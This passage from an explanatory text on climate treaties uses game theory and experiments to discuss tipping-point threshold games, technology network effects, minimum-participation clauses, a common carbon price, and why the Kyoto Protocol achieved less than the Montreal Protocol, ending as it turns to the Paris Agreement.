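A country like the other nine would have no reason to do this, because it would earn $5,000 million by joining and only $950 million once the club had collapsed. The threat makes sense only for a government that expects to lose from the agreement itself, because it sells oil and gas or because it thinks warming will do its country little harm. The United States is the world's largest oil producer, and its government rejects the case for cutting emissions. If its threats changed votes at the IMO, they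 did so before it had to carry out any of them.

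## When is the problem one of coordination rather than free riding?

A climate club turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game by taxing imports from countries that stay out. The same change can happen without a tariff if countries fear a disaster they can avert only together, or if a clean technology gets cheaper as more of them adopt it. Negotiators can also write a treaty so that each country's effort depends on everyone else's.

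### A threshold that everyone can see

The examples so far have assumed that every tonne does the same damage. Suppose instead that the climate has a tipping point, a level of warming at which some large part of it, such as an ice sheet, changes abruptly and for good. The ten countries know exactly where it lies. They will stay below it only if all ten cut 100 million tonnes, which costs each country $5,000 million. If they cross it, each loses $8,000 million. (Leave the ordinary damage from each tonne aside.)

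If the other nine cut, the tenth pays $5,000 million to avoid losing $8,000 million, so it cuts too. If even one of the others holds out, the rest would spend their money without preventing the disaster, so nobody cuts. The game therefore has two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, one where all ten cut and one where none do. Nobody can free ride in the first, because the disaster follows if anyone drops out.

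That result holds only if all ten cuts are necessary. If six were enough, every country would want to be one of the four that don't cut, and the game would look more like chicken.

Now suppose that nobody knows where the tipping point is, and that the number of cuts needed to avoid it is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each cut then lowers the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. A cut costs the country that makes it $5,000 million, and the lower risk is worth $800 million to that country and $8,000 million to all ten together. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, although all ten would be better off if all cut.

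The dilemma returns even with much less uncertainty. If avoiding disaster takes either nine cuts or ten, with even odds, the tenth cut removes a 50% risk. That is worth $4,000 million to the country that makes it, which is still less than the cut costs. A worse disaster can remove the dilemma. If the number of cuts needed could be anywhere from one to ten, a cut pays for itself once each country stands to lose more than $50,000 million. Bilal and Känzig's large damage estimates imply a weaker incentive to free ride for the same reason.

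Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If the loss is equally likely to be $6,000 million or $10,000 million, a country that bases its decision on the average loss acts as if it would lose $8,000 million.

### What student groups do

Manfred Milinski and colleagues first tested this kind of game in 2008, with groups of six students. Each student received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all that money, depending on the group.

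A student who paid a fair share of €20 could keep the other €20. In a group that gave nothing, a student would keep €4 on average when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Half of the groups reached the target at 90% risk, one in ten at 50%, and none at 10%. Missing the target at 10% risk was hardly a failure, since those students did better by keeping their money. The 90% result is more worrying, because half of the groups missed a known target that was clearly worth reaching.

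One reason is that players who know the target can still disagree about who should pay. In Milinski and Innocenti's *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, 540 students at Nottingham played almost the same game in pounds. Many gave less than their fair share of £20 and relied on the others to make up the difference. The others often did, since missing the target would have cost them more. When too many players held back, the rest could not make up the difference, and everyone risked losing their savings. Some groups also faced smaller losses if they were behind schedule on set dates before the end. Their contributions rose just before those dates and dropped afterwards, and they reached the final target no more often than the other groups.

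In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students in groups of ten, let them communicate first, and varied what they knew. Each student could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

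Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew both its size and the threshold. All ten avoided it when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, no group avoided the loss, and only one of ten bought enough chips to lower the risk, to 93%. Students facing the uncertain threshold proposed on average that their group buy 166 chips, pledged 158 in total and bought 77. With a known threshold, all three figures were close to 150.

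Too much uncertainty about the threshold makes it unprofitable to buy another expensive chip. Each one costs its buyer a net €0.95. If the possible thresholds span R chips, one more chip cuts the risk by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. Buying it therefore pays only if R is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this limit in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups of ten for each range.

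| Threshold (chips) | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The break occurs where the formula predicts, between a range of 10 and a range of 20. But students on the side where pure self-interest predicts zero contributions still gave something, mostly by buying the cheap chips. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do.

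Research on tipping points might eventually narrow the range. Some systems fluctuate in recognisable ways as they approach a tipping point, and scientists hope to use these fluctuations as an early warning. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 40 groups of six play the ten-round game with a $120 target. In three of the four treatments, the groups knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Groups told halfway through that it was between $108 and $132 gave $124 on average, compared with $101 for groups that received no warning. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, made little difference. Only two of the ten groups given the precise warning gave the $132 that would have made them safe.

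### From students to states

The real thresholds are far less certain than those in the experiments where the students failed. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets have tipped before at an atmospheric CO2 concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. The concentration is now above 420. The 2°C limit that governments adopted is a political choice, and Hurlstone and colleagues point out that no scientific consensus places a threshold there.

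It is unclear how far results from students apply to governments. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 sources and found that 92 studies had used only students. In most studies players gave money to a common pot, whereas cutting emissions often means giving up something profitable. Few studies let players talk to each other, as governments do at climate conferences. Two studies also found that how much people cooperate in a game may be a poor predictor of how much they give to real climate projects.

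A minister answers to voters and industries at home, commits other people's money, and will meet the same counterparts next year. So we can infer almost nothing about the odds for states from the share of student groups that avoid disaster. The comparison between treatments is more informative. The students, the money and the rules were the same, and only the knowledge of the threshold changed, so the experiments are good evidence that uncertainty alone can remove an incentive to cooperate. It is harder to know whether fear of a tipping point would be enough for governments if scientists did locate it, because governments differ in what they stand to lose.

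*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) models 12 unequal world regions. Above 2°C of warming, a tipping event that doubles climate damage becomes possible, and its yearly probability rises by 0.7 percentage points with each further degree. No single region's cut determines whether disaster is avoided, much as in the ten-country case with an unknown threshold. The threat makes members of a climate coalition cut more as a precaution, which makes it more attractive to stay outside and leave the cutting to them. In the simulations this second effect is stronger, so the coalition shrinks and world emissions end up higher than without the threat.

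In Cai and colleagues' model, India leaves the coalition when warming reaches 2°C, around 2046, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after the tipping event. The dates and which countries leave depend on the numbers they put in, and they prove the mechanism only for identical regions. Still, their result gives some reason to doubt that governments will cooperate more as the danger approaches.

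### Technologies that get cheaper as others adopt them

Scientists have a limited ability to locate a tipping point, but governments have some influence over what clean technology costs. Suppose a technology would let each of the ten countries avoid 100 million tonnes of emissions a year, at an extra cost of $4,000 million. At $10 a tonne, each country would gain only $1,000 million from its own cut, so it would lose $3,000 million by adopting the technology. It therefore waits for the others to adopt, and the problem is still one of free riding.

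Now suppose that each other country that adopts lowers the cost by $500 million, perhaps because ships can refuel with clean fuel in more ports. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Other countries that have adopted | Extra cost of adopting | Own benefit from less warming | Net gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 | −3,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 1,000 | −1,500 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
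| 7 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 9 | −500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

Once seven countries have switched, the other three gain by switching too. In *Tipping climate negotiations* (2012), Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther call a group like those seven a tipping set, because its switch leads all the others to switch. They argue that climate negotiations have such a set.

Barrett is more cautious. *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) concludes that a treaty built around a new technology generally does no better than one about emissions. The exception is a technology with increasing returns, which becomes more worthwhile for each country as others adopt it. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) therefore recommends that negotiators set worldwide standards for technologies and fuels, one sector at a time, instead of national emission targets. An earlier paper, *Climate treaties and the imperative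 of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), recommended separate but linked agreements for different gases.

Oil tankers are the usual precedent. Crews used to wash out their tanks at sea, and nobody could watch them all. The MARPOL treaty of the 1970s required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, which inspectors can see in port. A ship barred from many ports is worth less to its owner, so each port that enforces the standard gives owners everywhere more reason to meet it.

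But a coordination game can also settle in the bad equilibrium. A government that expects no other country to build hydrogen ports, for example, does better not to build one. Narita and Wagner show in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies* that the network effect that makes full cooperation stable also makes each country less certain of what the others will adopt. For some technologies in their model, expectations alone decide whether adoption becomes widespread.

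### Paying for the breakthrough

Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009) answer Barrett in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* by pointing out that research can also lower the cost of adoption. In the ten-country example, every country will adopt a technology on its own once it costs no more than the $1,000 million of damage it spares that country. If all ten adopt at that cost, each gains $10,000 million from the cuts and pays $1,000 million for its own. Each would therefore be willing to pay up to $9,000 million towards the research that lowers the cost to that level, provided the research would fail without its share.

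This is a threshold game in which the threshold is a research budget instead of a tipping point. It has a good equilibrium in which every country pays and a bad one in which none does. Hoel and de Zeeuw find that a large, stable coalition can improve on the good equilibrium by spending either more or less than the countries would without it. But they assume everyone knows how much research is needed. If nobody does, research has the same problem as the uncertain tipping point, because one country's share raises the odds of success only a little.

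### Solar, wind and batteries

No treaty of this kind covered solar panels. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power in the 2000s, and its electricity customers paid for panels that were then far too expensive to compete. Chinese firms, with state support, built factories to supply the new market. Costs fell as output grew, and every other country got cheaper panels without paying to bring the cost down. Neither government acted purely for the climate, since both wanted a solar industry.

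Between 2010 and 2024 the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% and from new onshore wind farms by about 70%, while battery prices fell by about 90%. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculated that about nine tenths of the renewable capacity that started up in 2024 was cheaper than the cheapest new fossil alternative. Where the clean option is cheaper, even a country that cares nothing about the climate should choose it, so that choice involves no free-rider problem.

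The free-rider problem remains for emissions as a whole. A new solar farm may cost less than a new coal plant but more than the fuel for an existing one. Solar power needs storage to supply homes at night, and poor countries pay high interest on projects whose costs come almost entirely up front. Clean steel, cement and jet fuel still cost more than the conventional versions. In the cost estimates that Bilal and Känzig used, cuts worth making even if warming did no harm covered 23% of American emissions. That is a large share to cut without any cooperation, but most emissions would remain.

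Learning effects also differ from network effects. When costs fall because firms gain experience, the country that pays first benefits all the others, so free riding can delay the early stage. After that stage, adoption spreads without a treaty. With hydrogen ports or charging standards, a country still needs to know what the others will do.

### A treaty that starts only when enough countries join

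Negotiators can build a threshold into a treaty with a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only after a certain number of countries have ratified it. Suppose the ten countries sign a treaty that requires cuts of 100 million tonnes and takes effect only if all ten ratify it. If the other nine join, the tenth gets $5,000 million a year by joining and $950 million by staying out, because without it nobody else is bound to make deep cuts. All ten joining is therefore an equilibrium, whereas the same treaty without the clause would shrink to three members.

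If the clause required only eight members, exactly eight countries would join. Each member would earn $3,400 million, and each of the two outsiders would earn $6,550 million. A country that did not know which group it would be in could expect about $4,030 million, so it should prefer the stricter clause.

If one country refuses, the other nine would do better to drop the clause and go on without the holdout, which knows this. Chander and Tulkens's threat to tear up a treaty has the same weakness, though a clause at least puts the threat in writing before anyone has refused. Real clauses are also much looser. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each required 55 parties and 55% of the relevant emissions to take effect, and neither ends if a member later leaves.

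### One price for everyone

Martin Weitzman proposed in 2014 that countries negotiate a single carbon price, instead of each setting its own cut. In the ten-country example, a common price of p dollars makes every country cut p million tonnes. One country's payoff, in millions of dollars, is then

10 × 10p − p²/2

which is highest at p = 100. A purely selfish government would therefore argue for the efficient price, because whatever it asks of itself it also asks of the other nine. David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft summed up the idea in 2015 as "I will if you will".

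Unequal countries find it harder to agree. The three countries from the section on treaties bear $50, $40 and $10 of damage from each tonne emitted, so they would want common prices of $150, $120 and $30. Weitzman suggested that countries might vote on the price, and a majority of these three would back $120, not far from the efficient $100. But the third country would then lose $3,600 million a year, whereas it would gain $950 million with no agreement. It would need a payment or the threat of a tariff to join.

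In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the idea with 500 participants in Munich. Groups of four, whose members had unequal budgets and benefits, negotiated contributions to a common project. In some groups, each member set its own contribution, as under the Paris Agreement. Others had to agree unanimously on a separate figure for each member, as negotiators tried to do for the Kyoto Protocol. In the rest, each member proposed a minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who took part. Under that rule, a generous player could never be committed to more than the least willing player had proposed.

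| What the group negotiated | Members who took part | Investment if binding | Investment if not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's own contribution | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate figure for each member | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everybody | 82% | 83% | 52% |

(Investment is a percentage of the best total for the group, and the first column is for binding agreements.)

Groups that bargained over separate figures agreed only 43% of the time. When the four members were identical, bargaining over separate figures did as well as the common minimum, which suggests that a common minimum helps mainly because unequal parties can't agree on a fair set of separate figures.

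As the last column shows, the design cannot enforce the agreed price, and a country that quietly charges less still gains until the others react. Schmidt and Ockenfels also warn that with nearly 200 countries the lowest proposal could be close to zero, and they suggest starting with a club of large economies.

Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, tried a more lifelike version. At six one-day conferences, students who had prepared the positions of ten countries or blocs met in two committees. One committee set a common goal and let each country choose its own binding target. The other negotiated a single carbon price for 2030, 2040 and 2050. The carbon-price committees cut emissions by about 20% on average over the three dates, and the individual-target committees by about 5%. The difference was statistically significant only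 for 2050. In 2030, emissions rose by about 8% in both types of committee.

More countries voted for the carbon price, 93% compared with 80%, although it bound them more tightly. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia expected to lose fuel sales if others priced carbon, so they offered their votes in return for a lower price, and often got it. The students also had an advantage that diplomats lack, because their instructions stated that countries had already agreed on a common carbon price, protected by a border tax, and they had only to decide how high it should be.

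## Why did the Kyoto Protocol achieve less than the ozone treaty?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. By the mid-2000s, emissions of the chemicals that damage it had fallen by more than 95%, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In Kyoto in 1997, after years of negotiation, governments agreed on their first binding limits for greenhouse gases, but world emissions kept rising.

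### What Kyoto required

The Kyoto Protocol limited the average emissions of nearly forty industrialised countries in 2008–2012. Together the limits came to about 5% below 1990 levels. The EU had to cut by 8%, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, and Australia could emit 8% more. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits.

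Each country with a limit received allowances equal to that limit and could sell any it didn't use. It could also earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. Trading moves the cuts to wherever they cost least, as in Heitzig and colleagues' scheme, but it does not make any country join.

Kyoto's penalties were weak. A country that missed its target only had to make up 1.3 times its shortfall later and stop selling allowances until it was back on course. Making the penalties legally binding required an amendment, which the parties never adopted. A member could leave on a year's notice, and a country that never joined faced no penalty.

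### Who left and who stayed

Kyoto's 55% threshold for entry into force counted only industrialised countries' 1990 CO2 emissions. Barrett pointed out in 1998 that the treaty could therefore start without the United States, which looked likely to stay out. The Clinton administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against any deal that exempted developing countries. President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001.

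The United States produced about 36% of the group's emissions, so its refusal gave Russia, with 17%, a veto. Russia's emissions had been far below its limit since its economy collapsed in the 1990s, so it stood to earn money by selling allowances. It still delayed ratification until late 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. The treaty took effect in February 2005.

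Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol with a target of 6% below its 1990 emissions, but by 2010 it was emitting well over 10% more than in 1990. Its government said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later, before anyone could hold it to account for the shortfall.

Russia, Ukraine and other formerly communist countries ended the first period with a surplus of allowances, by some estimates about 13 billion tonnes. Critics called it "hot air" because it came from factories that had closed for reasons unrelated to the climate. A country short of allowances could buy them from Russia and meet its target without anyone cutting emissions. Most of the likely buyers promised not to use them, but the surplus was big enough to cover many years of missed targets.

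In 2012 the remaining members agreed on an amendment that set a second period, from 2013 to 2020, with an average cut of 18% from 1990 levels. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets. The amendment needed so many ratifications that it did not come into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Researchers have estimated in several ways what countries would have emitted without the treaty.

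Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, compared how average emissions changed between 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 in 40 countries with and without Kyoto targets. Together these countries produced more than 80% of the world's CO2. Countries may be readier to accept a target if they expect their emissions to fall anyway. To separate this from the effect of the targets, Aichele and Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes. Countries that joined the court were also likely to ratify Kyoto, but joining it should not affect how much coal they burn.

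Aichele and Felbermayr found that a Kyoto target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. It did not lower the country's carbon footprint, meaning the emissions caused by everything its people consume and invest in, including what other countries produce. Imported emissions rose by about 14 percentage points relative to domestic ones. (The figure was 17 points in their 2011 working paper.) A country that had emitted 100 tonnes, with balanced imports and exports of emissions, would now emit 93 tonnes and import 13 more than it exported, so its footprint would be 106 tonnes. They concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on world emissions.

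That conclusion is less secure than the 7% figure. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just as most countries were ratifying Kyoto, and the share of world emissions embodied in traded goods rose from 9% in 2002 to 15% in 2007. Comparing countries with and without targets removes only the part of this boom that affected both groups equally. Governments that favour an international court may also favour other climate measures. The data also end a year before the targets began to apply.

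Aichele and Felbermayr's other work gives a lower leakage rate. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), they studied trade between pairs of countries and found that those with targets imported about 8% more embodied carbon from those without, and that these imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive. In a VoxEU column, they compared the extra imports with the domestic emissions savings, which they estimated at between 0% and 9%. The extra imports cancelled about 40% of the savings at their median estimate of 2.85%, and about 12% at the 9% estimate. Most other leakage estimates for large economies are between 5% and 30%, so a complete offset looks unlikely.

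In *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) used the synthetic control method. They compared each large emitter that had a target with a mix of places that had none, weighted to match the country's emissions before the treaty. Any later gap between the two would be the treaty's effect. They found very little evidence of an effect.

Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a related method to compare industrialised countries as a group with a predicted "No-Kyoto" path. Countries that ratified emitted about 7% less than predicted, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. Kim, Tanaka and Matsuoka (2020), in *Environmental and economic effectiveness of the Kyoto Protocol*, paired countries in the group with similar ones outside it and also found lower CO2 emissions, along with lower GDP in the long run.

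These results conflict less than they seem to, because Almer and Winkler could have missed an effect as small as Maamoun's. A stand-in for a single country has to match it very closely before a gap of a few per cent stands out from normal variation. Winkler told Climate Foresight, in *No, it wasn't successful*, that nobody will ever get a definitive answer but any reductions were minimal.

Isaksen (2018) lists three weaknesses in earlier studies of European air pollution treaties that also apply to Kyoto. Countries may join when their emissions are already falling, they may start cutting before they ratify, and the treaty may affect the countries used for comparison. The last of these makes Kyoto look more effective than it was. If steel production moves from Germany to a country without a target, emissions fall in Germany and rise in the other country, so comparing the two counts the move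 twice.

Even the favourable estimates imply a small global effect. The countries that kept their targets in the first period produced a little over a fifth of world emissions, so a 7% cut in their emissions is about 1.5% of the world total. World CO2 emissions grew by about 33% between 1995 and 2007, or 2.4% a year, so Kyoto would have offset seven or eight months of growth. If higher emissions in other countries cancelled 40% of the cut, it would have offset less than five months.

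### Why nearly everyone complied

All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol to the end of its first period met their targets, and only nine of them needed to buy allowances or credits to do so. Sunstein had expected widespread non-compliance.

Kyoto achieved less partly because its targets suited the countries that accepted them. The formerly communist countries had met theirs before the commitment period began. The EU's 8% cut was easier than it looked because Germany had closed much of East Germany's heavy industry after 1990 and Britain was replacing coal with North Sea gas. Sunstein argues that the commitments generally fitted countries' material interests, including those of some that appeared altruistic. The 2008 financial crisis then reduced industrial output during the commitment period.

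The countries for which compliance would have been expensive were outside the treaty. The United States never joined and Canada left, so neither counts as a violator. This supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's view that states comply with treaties that require little of them. It also fits Barrett's claim that getting countries to take part is harder than getting them to comply.

Some governments did make an effort they might otherwise have avoided. The EU created its carbon market largely to meet its Kyoto target. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* reports the reduction described in its title, but it cannot show how emissions changed worldwide. Felbermayr (2018) also concluded that the protocol affected outcomes despite the leakage and the lack of enforcement.

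### How the ozone treaty worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. More ultraviolet radiation would then reach the ground and cause skin cancer and cataracts. American shoppers more than halved their purchases of spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. European governments thought the evidence speculative and refused to follow. Britain was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers.

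In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal negotiations of 1987, the United States proposed to cut CFCs by 95% and the Europeans proposed a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998. Later agreements tightened this, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had limits | All members, with ten extra years for developing countries | Industrialised countries only |
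| What it took to start | 11 countries with two thirds of world use | 55 countries, with 55% of industrialised countries' CO2 |
| Cost of staying out | No trade with members in the chemicals or in products containing them | None |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund to pay their extra costs | Mainly payments for projects that earned credits |
| Later rounds | Stricter limits, covering more chemicals | Fewer countries with limits |

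The ozone treaty's trade restrictions work much like the tariff in a climate club. A country outside the treaty could not buy CFCs from members or sell them refrigerators containing the gas, so staying out became less attractive with every new member. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had warned that producers could move to countries without limits, and the ban also blocked this main route for leakage.

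The fund was a side payment of the kind that Chander and Tulkens describe. India and China argued that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. India and China joined the treaty only after the other parties had agreed to pay. Sunstein puts the initial sum at $400 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of replacing the world's coal plants.

It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont lobbied against strict controls until 1986, when it had made progress on safe substitutes and came out in favour of an international limit. Sunstein thinks American producers probably saw a chance to sell the substitutes worldwide, where they had an advantage over foreign rivals. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed them in secret. A treaty limiting CFCs everywhere would create a market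 for the substitutes, so the industry gained from a limit it would have resisted if only the United States had imposed it.

Many of the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but can trap thousands of times as much heat as CO2, tonne for tonne. In 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, the parties extended the treaty to cover HFCs. Rich countries are to cut HFC use by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80% to 85% in the 2040s. The Kigali Amendment uses the treaty's existing fund, and members will stop trading HFCs with non-members in 2033. American manufacturers, who had newer substitutes to sell, lobbied for the amendment, and the US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

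The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol did not intend it as a climate agreement, but the CFCs it phased out are also strong greenhouse gases, so it has almost certainly prevented more warming than Kyoto. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists it among the most important climate agreements.

### What the United States stood to gain

The US Environmental Protection Agency compared the costs and benefits of the Montreal cuts in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The amounts cover only the United States and people born before 2075, and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

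| | United States cuts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net gain | 1,352 | 3,554 |

Almost all of the benefit came from avoided skin cancer deaths, which the agency valued at $3 million each. Even if the United States had cut alone, its benefits would have been 65 times its costs. In the ten-country example, that is like a country gaining $10 for each tonne it avoids at a cost of 15 cents. Free riding makes no sense at that price, so the United States did not need a treaty to justify its own cuts.

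The United States stood to gain $2,200 billion more if other countries joined than if it cut alone, at no extra cost to itself. The forecasts that Sunstein cites put ozone loss without any controls at 15.7% by 2050 and 50% by 2100. If only the United States cut its CFC use, the loss would be 10.4% in 2050 but 49% in 2100, because CFC use in the rest of the world would keep growing. Cutting alone would therefore have delayed the loss by a few decades, and only a treaty could prevent it.

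The agency's estimate of the benefits looks high. It expected ozone loss to kill 3.7 million Americans, whereas a 1997 Canadian study estimated that 333,500 skin cancer deaths would be avoided worldwide by 2060. Part of the gap comes from the periods they cover, since cancers appear late in life and ozone loss builds up slowly. The low discount rate of 2% also raised the estimated benefits. At a rate of 6%, the cancer benefits under the treaty were still about 12 times the costs. If the benefits of acting alone shrank in the same proportion, they would be between four and five times the costs. They would exceed the costs even if the agency had overstated them tenfold.

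Sunstein reports that, unlike the ozone treaty, Kyoto would have left the United States worse off even if every party complied, according to influential estimates at the time. On those estimates, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. They assumed climate damage at the low end of what economists now believe, and Bilal and Känzig's figures would reverse the result, but American politicians in 1997 were not using such high figures. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, a reply to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw questions whether cost-benefit analysis explains what the United States did about either treaty.

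### Better design or an easier problem?

If the largest user of CFCs would have cut alone, the Montreal Protocol may only have recorded cuts that countries would have made anyway. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested this on the CFC cuts that countries made in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits applied. If each country counts only its own benefit, richer countries should cut more, since they can afford more protection from cancer. The cuts rose almost in line with national income, which fits a Nash equilibrium without cooperation.

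Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that the World Resources Institute had filled large gaps in the emissions data with estimates, which overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the UN. The estimating procedure may itself have created the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers had these figures at the time, so their decisions responded to them. That is a fair defence of using the data to describe what governments believed, but a weaker one for measuring what governments did, which the test requires.

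Murdoch and Sandler may be right about the late 1980s, but their test covers early cuts, made mostly by rich countries. It provides little evidence on whether China and India would have given up CFCs in the 1990s, or whether Europe would have gone beyond the freeze it wanted. In *Why cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) studied which countries ratified the treaty, and they rejected free riding as a motive. This result fits either explanation, because there would be no free riding if cuts paid for themselves, or if the trade restrictions had already made free riding unprofitable.

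Barrett credits the ozone treaty's design. Sunstein mostly agrees but notes that Barrett puts more weight on enforcement and leakage. The strongest evidence that design mattered is the forecast for 2100. Protecting the ozone layer depended on countries for which cutting emissions was not obviously worthwhile, and the trade restrictions and the fund gave them a reason to join. The evidence that ozone was an easier problem is strongest for the United States, which started cutting nine years before the treaty and then pushed other countries to do the same.

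The two explanations also depend on each other. Montreal's members could threaten to stop trading in CFCs because the goods concerned were a small part of world trade, and they could afford the fund because substitutes were cheap. Making nearly everything that countries produce emits carbon. The same trade ban under Kyoto would have covered most manufactured goods, so few governments would have believed the threat, and the same kind of fund would have needed hundreds of times the money. Better rules could have improved on Kyoto, which had no penalty for staying out and could take effect without the largest emitter, but copying Montreal's rules would not have produced the same results.

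### Do treaties usually work?

In 2022 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a synthesis by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues of 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Poirier and Hoffman's summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. Treaties negotiated among more countries also tended to achieve less, perhaps because every country had to accept each provision.

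Down To Earth's *More harm than good* (2022) lists the Kyoto Protocol among the treaties that did worse than those on trade and finance. The Montreal Protocol is an exception that the synthesis would predict, since countries that did not join lost trade. Trade treaties are also easier to enforce, because a country that breaks one can lose access to its partners' markets.

The synthesis is weaker evidence about environmental treaties than its headline finding suggests. It covers only five of them, two with enforcement mechanisms, which is too few to separate the effect of enforcement from the treaties' other differences. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and sulphur emissions, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was.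 A modest cut in emissions across a few dozen countries, such as the 7% that some studies attribute to Kyoto, could easily count as no effect.

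## What has the Paris Agreement changed?

Kyoto set limits for rich countries only, and the largest of them stayed out. Governments failed to negotiate a broader successor at Copenhagen in 2009. Most large emitters then announced targets of their own choosing, and in December 2015 the Paris Agreement made that practice permanent.

### Pledges without penalties

The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each party writes and submits its own emissions pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and decides how much to cut and what to count. In the first round, the EU promised a cut from its 1990 emissions, India promised to emit less per unit of GDP, and China promised that its CO2 emissions would peak around 2030.

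The binding duties are procedural. Every five years, each party must submit a new pledge, which is supposed to go further than its last one. Each party must also regularly report its emissions and progress for experts to review. The parties assess their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and completed the first in Dubai in 2023. No party has a legal duty to meet its target, and the committee that oversees compliance has no power to punish.

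The American delegation insisted that the targets not be legally binding, because binding targets would have needed the Senate's approval. On the last day in Paris, it found that the final text said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, where it had expected "should", and the hosts changed the word back. President Obama could then join without a Senate vote, but a later president could leave just as easily, on a year's notice.

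Before the United States left in 2026, the agreement had 195 parties, counting the EU. Only Iran, Libya and Yemen had not ratified it.

### What to expect from such a treaty

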